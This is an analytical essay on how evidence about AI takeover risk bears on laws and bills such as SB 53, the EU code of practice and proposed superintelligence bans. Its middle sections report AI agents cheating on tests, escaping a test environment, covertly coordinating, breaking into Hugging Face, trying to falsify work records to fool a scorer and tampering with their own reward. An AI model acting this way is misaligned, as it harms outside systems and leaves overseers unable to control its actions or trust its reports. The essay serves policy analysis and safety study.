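Lofgren and Wiener were partly arguing about different questions. The complaint that AI has never helped to create a pathogen is compatible with evidence that it might soon do so. They disagreed more directly about whether the bill would work. Lofgren pointed out that it made developers liable under unfinished guidance. Wiener replied that a legislature that waits for completely clear standards will never pass a law.

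Newsom wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action", but he also called for rules based on "empirical evidence and science" and for an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He didn't define "trajectory analysis", but it would have to include a forecast. His main objection was that the bill covered models based on their cost and size, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings. He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security, because small specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous as large ones. He offered no evidence for that prediction, which supports a broader law at least as much as it supports a veto.

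Representative Lofgren praised Governor Newsom's veto of the California AI bill and repeated that any framework for AI risk should rest on empirical data, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024). Google thanked Newsom, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", and complained that Newsom had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The newsletter Transformer wrote that "evidence-based policy" had suddenly become a popular phrase, and that many of the people using it doubted that AI could ever be catastrophic and implied that governments should leave such risks alone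 until they knew more.

Casper and colleagues also group Newsom with Lofgren, as politicians who opposed the bill because it addressed future risks that nobody had observed. This fairly describes Lofgren's letter but not Newsom's message, in which he explicitly disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He may also have had reasons unrelated to evidence. At a conference that month, he said he wanted to maintain California's dominance and innovation while addressing "some of those more extreme concerns", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). A year after the veto he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which built on the California report.

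The veto settles little about takeover, because Wiener insisted that the bill wasn't about "Terminator" risks. But the same three questions apply. A government that waited for evidence that a takeover had happened would be too late to prevent it. People argue much more about whether one could happen than about whether a particular law would help, although researchers could collect some evidence about the law now. For example, they could hide AI chips in a data centre and see whether inspectors find them. If the inspectors usually failed, a treaty that relied on them would be a poor choice even for a government that accepted MIRI's estimate.

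## What tests and incidents can measure, and how far that bears on takeover

Researchers can't test a takeover directly, but they can test for the abilities and behaviours it would require. These include hacking, working for long periods without help, deceiving people and disobeying instructions. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), for example, assesses models for cyberattacks, manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. The Sanders–Casar bill in the US Congress has a similar list.

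Precursor tests are better at ruling danger out than at confirming it. If a takeover requires hacking, a model that can't hack can't take over. Being able to hack is much weaker evidence that a model is dangerous, because harmless models can have the same skill. The tests therefore provide less reassurance as models start to pass them.

### Capability thresholds, risk thresholds and marginal risk

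A government or company that relies on precursors has to decide which test results are too dangerous. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish two kinds of limit. A risk threshold is a limit on how much risk is acceptable. One might be that a model may not raise the chance of cybercriminals doing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. A capability threshold is an ability that makes a model too dangerous without further safety measures.

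Risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they limit what people worry about, but it is easier to evaluate what a model can do than how much harm will follow. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then base their decisions mainly on capabilities. For takeover, the difficult step is setting the capability thresholds. To work out which abilities would push the risk above, say, one in a million, someone would have to know how likely a takeover becomes once a model has those abilities. Nobody can establish that probability, so companies have to choose the abilities by judgement.

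A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. The threshold covers only capability, not how often such a model would do harm, so a model could meet it whether it is locked in a laboratory or available for anybody to download.

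Marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to that of existing technology, is a useful measure for hacking. Criminals broke into networks long before they had AI, so an analyst can ask how many more break-ins a new model would cause. But the result depends on what counts as existing technology. If each developer compares its new model only with the best one already on sale, every release may look harmless while the total risk keeps growing. Ten releases that each raise the damage from hacking by 10% would multiply it by about 2.6.

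### A network with no planted way in

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitated a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Unlike earlier ranges, it had no weak path for models to find. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every run they completed.

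| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

This is a measurement, unlike a p(doom), and statisticians can say how precise it is. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network were 78%, it would succeed twelve times in a row only about 5% of the time, so the true rate is probably higher.

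But the rate applies only to this network under these conditions. AISI had switched off the safeguards against hacking that the public versions have. *OpenAI Cracks the Hardest "Hacker Exam" in Five Hours* (Chen, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, adds that the network was smaller than a typical company's, that no security staff were watching it, and that a configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The test can't show whether the models could avoid detection in a real network, stay there for long or do damage.

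AISI nevertheless regards the result as a lower bound on what the models can do. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI also said the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet the "Critical" threshold.

### How often agents cheat

A model that can hack may be harmless if it hacks only when people ask it to. Researchers therefore also test whether AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) keep to their instructions. One common failure is reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to pass an automated check instead of doing the task.

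The security startup Gray Swan publishes cheating rates for 20 models and lists them under loss of control. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan tests each model in 25 scenarios across 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. The rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

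These differences suggest that developers have a good deal of influence over cheating, which is encouraging. But if even the 0.8% rate held in everyday use, a company that ran a million tasks a day would have 8,000 cases of cheating a day, though most would presumably be minor, such as a deleted file. The seven lowest rates all belonged to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into real computer systems a few months earlier. Their newer models may well behave better, but a low score in 25 scenarios can't show how a model will behave in a situation the testers didn't think of.

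### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a more capable research model that it never intended to release. It had turned off some safeguards to see the most the models could do, and ran the tests in an environment that was supposed to isolate them from the internet. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its agents had got out of that environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to do well on the test.

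According to OpenAI's later technical report, the agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They gained access to some internal data and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

The agents were supposed to work separately but had found a way to exchange messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which the research organisation carried out with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files, and that 700 of them took part in the attack. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could fool it, whereas OpenAI had first said they were after the test's solutions. Some risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments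 to produce information for the group. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their work, because they wrongly believed the scorer would check those records.

OpenAI had missed several warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected unusual activity, and investigators traced it to agents in the same kind of test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over one of its internal systems. It shut the system down, made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, the day before the agents reached the internet. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its own systems and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day.

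OpenAI then deactivated the research model and restricted its test environments, which slowed its research somewhat. It also paused some training for two weeks, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. Members of Congress demanded urgent action, according to *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

Such behaviour may spread easily between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents saw that a teammate had cheated and that the cheat was accepted, 94% of them cheated too. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If this holds outside the laboratory, the cheating rate for agents working alone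 could greatly understate the rate for a large group.

### Anthropic's pause

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check more than 141,000 runs of its own hacking tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, so the models hadn't escaped from anything. In a separate AISI test, which deliberately allowed internet access, Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions online. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* describes AISI's findings about agents from both companies.

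Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor security and two faults in the models: recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task, and motivated reasoning. The test instructions had told the models that their surroundings were simulated, and when the models found signs of the real internet, they may have interpreted those signs in ways that let them keep believing this. Anthropic acknowledges that it contributed to the confusion, since it had told Claude that there was no internet access and, in one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real website.

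Anthropic paused external hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. It resumed testing with a monitor that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. Most of the training was running again by the end of August.

Developers also run their own tests for this kind of misbehaviour. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it internally, and that the company monitors the model's full runs, including its written reasoning.

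To look for a cause of the misbehaviour, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible, then tested it in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack simulated outside systems. It would also tamper with its own reward and give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. This is good evidence that flawed training can cause such behaviour, but Anthropic doesn't believe it is the only cause.

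### Which parts of the scenario this supports

The new evidence supports some claims in MIRI's scenario much more than others. It supports the claim that AI is improving quickly. Between April and November, the best models went from following a planted route into a weakly defended network to finding their own route into a well-protected one. It would now be hard to dismiss the scenario by arguing that software can't break into secure systems by itself, but this progress doesn't prove that anybody will build a superintelligence.

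The Hugging Face incident also supports MIRI's view that a system can develop dangerous aims without anyone intending it. Nobody asked the agents to attack a company. They collected passwords and took control of other people's computers because doing so helped raise a test score, so no desire for power was necessary. MIRI makes a similar argument about why a system would resist being switched off, although there is no sign that these agents did.

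The evidence for lasting goals is much weaker. The agents pursued what OpenAI called "a rather narrow testing goal", which had little use beyond the test. MIRI could reasonably predict that lasting goals will develop, because companies are training agents for longer and longer projects and these agents already kept at this one for days, but that would still be a prediction.

The evidence is mixed on whether people would notice an attack by AI systems. OpenAI overlooked an attack by its own agents for about a week, but Hugging Face caught it without OpenAI's help. The agents also broke rules early and left extensive records, unlike a system that cooperates until it is sure of winning. A sceptic can take this as a sign that dangerous systems will give us plenty of warning. MIRI could answer that people catch only the careless systems. That may be true, but people would observe the same thing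 if there were no careful systems.

Nobody has tested whether an AI system could win against determined resistance. Zero Energy had no defenders, and at Hugging Face one company's security team was enough to stop the attack. Under the definitions regulators use, that attack was arguably a loss of control in the European sense but not in the stricter Singapore sense, because people regained control. There is no evidence on whether a takeover could be permanent, and there may never be any in advance, because a takeover that people reversed and then studied wouldn't have been permanent.

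### How far the evidence should move two readers

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a probability. When the probability is expressed as odds, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Two readers can update correctly on the same evidence and still disagree about the probability of takeover. Suppose one starts at 0.1% and the other at 10%, and both consider this year's test results and incidents five times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. The first reader's odds rise from 1 to 999 to 5 to 999, or about 0.5%. The second reader's rise from 1 to 9 to 5 to 9, or about 36%.

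| Likelihood ratio | Reader who starts at 0.1% | Reader who starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the evidence is irrelevant) | 0.1% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 18% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 36% |
| 25 | 2.4% | 74% |

The evidence might not change which policy either reader wants. With the invented payoffs in the earlier example, restricting AI was worthwhile if the chance of takeover was above about 1%. The first reader's estimate is still below that threshold, and the second's was above it from the start. To raise the first reader's estimate above the threshold, the evidence would have to be more than ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not.

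The ratio of five is also invented. A sceptic might argue that the ratio for the Hugging Face incident is close to one, because agents with strong hacking skills and a habit of cheating would attack a website holding clues about their test whether or not a future superintelligence would seize power. Someone who thinks that cheating by current agents has the same cause as power-seeking by a future superintelligence would choose a higher ratio. No experiment can settle which ratio is right, because that would require comparing worlds in which takeover is a real danger with worlds in which it isn't.

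Multiplying the ratios for separate incidents would also overstate the evidence, because the incidents aren't independent. OpenAI's and Anthropic's both happened during hacking tests with safeguards off, and the two companies train their models in similar ways. Five independent pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of five, would raise the first reader's estimate from 0.1% to 76%, but five reports of essentially the same problem should raise it much less.

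### Why a test result can mislead

Models can increasingly tell tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over. Anthropic's incidents suggest that believing it is in a test can also make a model more dangerous, because it may attack a real website that it thinks is simulated. Anthropic is still investigating how far its models realised that the systems were real. Until researchers can answer such questions reliably, they won't know whether a given test makes a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

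Cheating also makes it harder to measure ability. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found cheating in all of its capability tests, and notes that a model can seem to have solved a difficult problem when it has exploited a fault in the test. In the cybersecurity tests, all five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Investigators can review the transcripts but may miss some cases. The US standards agency NIST warns that its own counts show what its current tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model.

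Results also go out of date within months. In September, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reported that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. In December, AISI announced that the same model had broken into its hardened network in every completed run. The two tests may have used different standards of "hardened", so the results don't necessarily conflict. But the September result alone would have given a legislator a much more reassuring picture. Another of Irregular's results matters more for takeover. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on tasks that required evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, even though Astra was better at finding and exploiting flaws.

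AISI had expected Zero Energy to last much longer. Now that two models succeed every time, AISI can still use the range to test whether a new model is faster or cheaper, but not whether it could break into a harder network. AISI will have to keep building more difficult ranges, and five months is a long time to build one compared with the gap between new models. Chen reports AISI figures that put models anyone can download about four to six months behind the best ones. People who can remove the safeguards could therefore have access to similar hacking ability in 2027.

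### Regulating on partial evidence

Supporters of regulation can reply that governments have never required complete evidence for other hazards. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and operators misread the problem. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, operators again misread the problem, and part of the core melted. The US nuclear regulator then began to track such events systematically. It too calls them precursors, and it counts only those that created at least a one in a million chance of core damage. On this reasoning, waiting for a takeover before acting on the Hugging Face incident would repeat the mistake of ignoring Davis-Besse.

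The comparison is a good argument for investigating incidents and sharing the lessons, but the nuclear regulator's engineers have enough data on equipment failures to calculate how close each event came to disaster. Nobody can make that calculation for the Hugging Face break-in, because nobody knows what else would have to go wrong for a break-in by AI agents to become a takeover, or how likely that is.

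Partial evidence can also mislead. In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed banning the sweetener saccharin because it had caused bladder cancer in rats. Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead. Researchers later found that the cancers resulted from a process that doesn't occur in humans, and Congress ended the label requirement in 2000. Likewise, what a test finds in an AI model may be true of that model but not of a future superintelligence.

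The strength of the reply therefore depends on the rule. A law that requires companies to isolate their hacking tests, monitor them in real time and report escapes promptly would address something that has already happened at two leading companies, so its supporters don't need to mention takeover. The case for halting the development of superintelligence has to rely on claims about whether an AI would have lasting goals, whether people could resist it and whether a takeover would be permanent. This year's tests and incidents provide very little evidence on those questions.

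## How takeover scenarios have entered laws and bills

The AI laws now in force in California and the European Union cover parts of the takeover scenario, such as a model evading its developer's control, though neither mentions a takeover of humanity. Bills in the US Congress and the UK Parliament go further and would ban superintelligence itself. None of these laws or bills depends on a figure for the probability of a takeover. Their drafters used criteria that an official or a court has a better chance of establishing, such as a number of deaths, an amount of computation or a particular ability.

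### Damage figures and incident reports

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The law sets no numerical threshold for how probable a "foreseeable and material" risk must be.

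A takeover would pass the law's 50-death threshold long before it was complete, so the law doesn't need to describe takeovers to cover them. People can support the law without expecting a takeover, since most experts on the LEAP panel think AI will probably cause harm on about the scale of that threshold by 2050.

The main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The framework must cover the risk that a model used inside the company will circumvent oversight. This requirement is the part of the law closest to MIRI's scenario. But the law sets no minimum standard of safety, so a company can comply with a weak framework if the framework covers the required topics and the company follows it.

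Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. These incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include a model using deception to get around its developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would have to qualify as deception, and lawyers could argue about whether a hacking test was designed to provoke deception.

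New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. In a case about takeover risk, a court would have had to decide how much risk was reasonable without a usable estimate of its probability. Amendments negotiated by Governor Kathy Hochul removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation.

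Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is similar but adds annual independent audits from 2028. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, no other state had required such audits. Auditors can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but not whether it judged the risk of a takeover correctly.

### Loss of control in the European code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to assess their most capable models for four risks: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code lists deception, self-replication, resistance to having goals changed, and power-seeking among the possible sources of loss of control. Much of MIRI's argument therefore appears in the code as a list of things to investigate. A signatory can conclude that its model's risk of loss of control is acceptable, but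 it can't skip the assessment by arguing that the risk is speculative.

Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused. Developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission has had the power to enforce the Act against them since August 2026.

Of these measures, only the code explicitly requires an estimate of probability. But companies may give the estimate in words or numbers, so one could write that loss of control is "unlikely" and its impact "high". The exercise with NATO officers showed that people understand such words very differently. The code also lets companies set their own limits of acceptable risk, which they define mainly by what a model can do.

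The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but does not specify whether that probability is measured per conversation, per year, or in some other way. Suppose a chatbot gives one dangerous answer in every ten million conversations. The probability of harm in any one conversation is 0.00001%. If people have two billion conversations with it a year, they will get about 200 dangerous answers, and the probability of at least one is practically 100%. For harm this frequent, a regulator can avoid the ambiguity by counting cases per year.

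There are no past takeovers from which to calculate a probability. Any estimate must still specify a period, because a constant risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 3% over thirty years. It must also specify whose models it covers, because each developer could truthfully report a small risk from its own model while the risk from all models together was large. But these calculations don't help, because nobody can establish an annual figure such as 0.1% in the first place.

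### Computing power as a trigger

In September 2025 the US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938, which would make the government test advanced models. It would cover any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Congress Docket, a website that summarises bills. A developer can easily calculate how many operations it used, and an inspector could check the figure against the company's records. For example, 100,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second would reach the threshold in about a month.

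The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up the programme. Developers would have to take part and hand over their code, training data and model weights (the numbers that training produces) on request. Anyone who deployed an advanced system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. That isn't much for the largest companies, since OpenAI and Anthropic together take in more than $270 million a day.

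The department would have 360 days to recommend to Congress how to oversee such systems, and its proposals could include nationalisation. It would base them on its data about behaviour such as self-replication and "scheming", which the bill defines as deceiving people by hiding capabilities or subverting oversight. The bill is a way to produce evidence, as Casper and colleagues recommend, and legislators could support it whatever they think of MIRI's estimate. Developers would have to participate in the tests, but according to Congress Docket, nothing in the bill stops them from deploying a model that did badly.

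The trigger also becomes less useful with time. By Scher and colleagues' figures, a developer five years from now could match today's 10²⁶-operation model with about 4 × 10²³ operations. The bill lets the department propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

### The American ban

On 23 September 2026, Sanders and Casar unveiled a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. An official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

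The second definition is a takeover scenario written as a legal test. It refers to what a system could do, so a prosecutor wouldn't have to show that a takeover was likely. But the prosecutor would have to prove that the system could win a conflict with humanity, and nobody knows how to test that.

The bill therefore also targets earlier signs of superintelligence. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar told reporters that it would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Read literally, this would cover any chatbot that can play a convincing liar in a story, since it has some capacity to deceive humans, so the ban's effect would depend on how much of each capacity officials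 allowed.

Development of advanced AI would pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban, though it is hard to see how it could destroy one that met the second definition.

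Two other bills in Congress are much milder. According to Common Dreams, two House members from different parties introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on the day Sanders and Casar announced their plan, and the bill would have the standards agency NIST publish voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents safely. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from Rep. Sherman's office, describes a bill for research into the possibility that AI will become a "creature" with its own objectives rather than a tool.

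### The British ban

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the more elaborate British bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, on 8 September 2026. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can neutralise, displace or circumvent the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. Anyone who intentionally develops one, or recklessly risks doing so, could go to prison for life. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus a further amount for each day the offence continued. For a company with a turnover of £10 billion, that is up to £1 billion, plus about £1.4 million a day.

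To convict someone of recklessness, a court would have to find a "substantial risk" that their work could lead to superintelligence. Under the draft, the court must presume this risk, rather than estimate its probability, if the work materially improved an AI system's ability to hack, manipulate people into causing serious harm, acquire money or develop dangerous technology, in each case without meaningful human direction. The prosecution would still have to show that the developer didn't properly consider the risk, or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge would have stopped.

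The draft separately bans automated AI research because its success would make superintelligence more feasible. A company would commit a crime, with the same maximum penalties, if it let AI agents choose and design experiments to improve AI systems without a person approving each major stage in advance. The law could thus send people to prison on the basis of MIRI's claim that AI could speed up its own improvement, before anyone knew whether that claim was true.

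The home secretary would set the precautions that developers must take, but would first have to give Parliament a "precautionary assessment". This would describe how superintelligence might come about, how each precaution would help, and why the precautions restrict no more than necessary. The home secretary would have to update it at least every six months. The assessment can rely on "evidence or reasoning", so a minister could justify the rules without estimating the probability of a takeover. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably find this too permissive, although the assessment would at least expose the argument to public criticism.

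The home secretary could also order a developer to stop an activity for up to six months if a dangerous ability approached a level that threatened national security, even if the developer had broken no law. Winter and Bullock deliberately left powers like this out of their plan. Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that in September, members of the House of Lords also called for emergency powers, including an AI "kill switch".

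The ban would apply only to work done at least substantially in the United Kingdom. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, but most leading developers are American or Chinese, and the law would have little effect on work they did at home. The draft therefore requires the government to seek a worldwide ban and hold ministerial meetings about it every six months. Sobel argues in PoliticsHome that a superintelligence would endanger the country that built it as much as everyone else, which would give other governments a reason to join.

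The text also cites the wrong subsection in its penalty for ignoring the required precautions. It refers to 13(7), which covers the minister's duty to review the precautionary assessment, instead of 13(9), which contains the offence.

### Whose cognition a system has to match

News reports, including Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), described the American bill as a ban on systems that exceed human ability. The summary uses the word "match", which is a lower threshold, and doesn't specify which humans a system would have to match.

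If it means typical adults, the ban probably covers products already on sale. Current models can solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, translate between dozens of languages and break into a well-protected computer network, none of which most adults can do. A "broad range" of tasks doesn't have to include every task. Officials might then have to supervise the destruction of software that millions of people use at work. The sponsors presumably don't want this, since Casar said the bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs.

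If "human" means the best expert in each field, the ban might not cover any system until very late in AI development. A company could point to fields in which people still did better, and argue about how many fields make a broad range. A system that excelled at hacking and persuasion could be dangerous even if people still outperformed it in other fields.

Legislators could replace the phrase with a list of tests and pass marks. That would make the law clearer, but the Metaculus question about human-machine parity was precise in the same way, and Narayanan and Kapoor thought its answer meant little for policy. Developers could also stop just short of the pass marks, or train a model to do badly on the tests.

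S. 2938 defines superintelligence as AI that can operate autonomously over the long term, outperforms humans across domains and could modify itself to get around human control. Any vagueness in this definition matters less, because whether a company has duties depends on the number of computing operations, and no one faces prison based on the definition.

ControlAI's definition does not compare AI with humans. It has the opposite problem to "match or exceed", because nobody could show that a system was able to neutralise the armed forces without letting it try. But its weakest verb, "circumvent", could apply to a model that helps a spy ring avoid detection, if the damage to national security was serious enough. Most prosecutions would probably depend on the list of precursor abilities, which officials can test for.

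### From open letters to legislation

The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement about extinction in May 2023, and European and British leaders took it up quickly. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read it out in her annual address to the European Parliament that September. In November, at a summit in England, 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which they warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The same words appear in the preamble to the AI Act, which the EU adopted the following year. One way for developers to comply with the act is to follow the code of practice, which includes a section on loss of control.

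The tone had changed by the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. US Vice President JD Vance said there that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration, and within days Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. But the change in tone didn't carry over to the legal texts. The EU's code, published five months later, still included loss of control, and California passed SB 53 that September.

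The *Statement on Superintelligence* followed in October 2025, and a later bill drew on it. In March 2026 Sanders proposed halting construction of new AI data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. Among its reasons, a draft from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the statement's call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" and cites a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) went to the Commerce Committee on the day Sanders introduced it.

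British officials have been more cautious. The head of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, warned of possible future risks from autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". This warning led to a House of Lords debate in January 2026, according to the House of Lords Library. One peer asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat and seek an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The minister mentioned up to £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI controllable (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). Later that month, the government told the Lords that people still debate what superintelligence is and whether anyone can achieve it (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

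Company leaders began to support a slowdown if others slow down too. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic saying so in early 2026. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a call for governments to create a coordinated way to slow risky jumps in capability, according to *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (Scribner, 2026). By September, technology executives were urging the United Nations to act, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* reports (Barrett, 2026).

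Some employees went further than their leaders. Fortune quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind who endorsed the Sanders–Casar ban. The engineer said an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group that also worries about superintelligence, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

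President Trump has taken the opposite approach. At the UN General Assembly in September he again opposed what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". If he means this, he sees the danger of superintelligence as the chance that China might build it first. His administration has set up a voluntary review in which companies can give the government up to 30 days of early access to new models. But according to Scribner, the Commerce Department also forced Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline in June, and let Mythos return in a limited form once Anthropic had added safeguards.

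### Takeover, hacking and weapons as motives

These measures depend to different degrees on the concern that AI could escape control. If everything about that concern were deleted, SB 53 would keep its provisions on weapons and cyberattacks and nearly all its duties. The European code would keep three of its four risks. Testing under S. 2938 could still cover weapons and threats to infrastructure. The Sanders–Casar bill would lose its ban but could keep the pause and the new department. ControlAI's draft would have no purpose left, because it treats hacking and weapons development as signs that superintelligence is close.

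The summer's incidents fit both kinds of motive, because autonomous agents broke into real systems. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, presents them as proof that companies are losing control, and notes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to halt or pause work they couldn't do safely. It also warns that AI has helped create new viruses and might help create bioweapons. That warning supports restricting today's models but does little to support a ban on superintelligence, since it concerns something people can already do with weaker systems.

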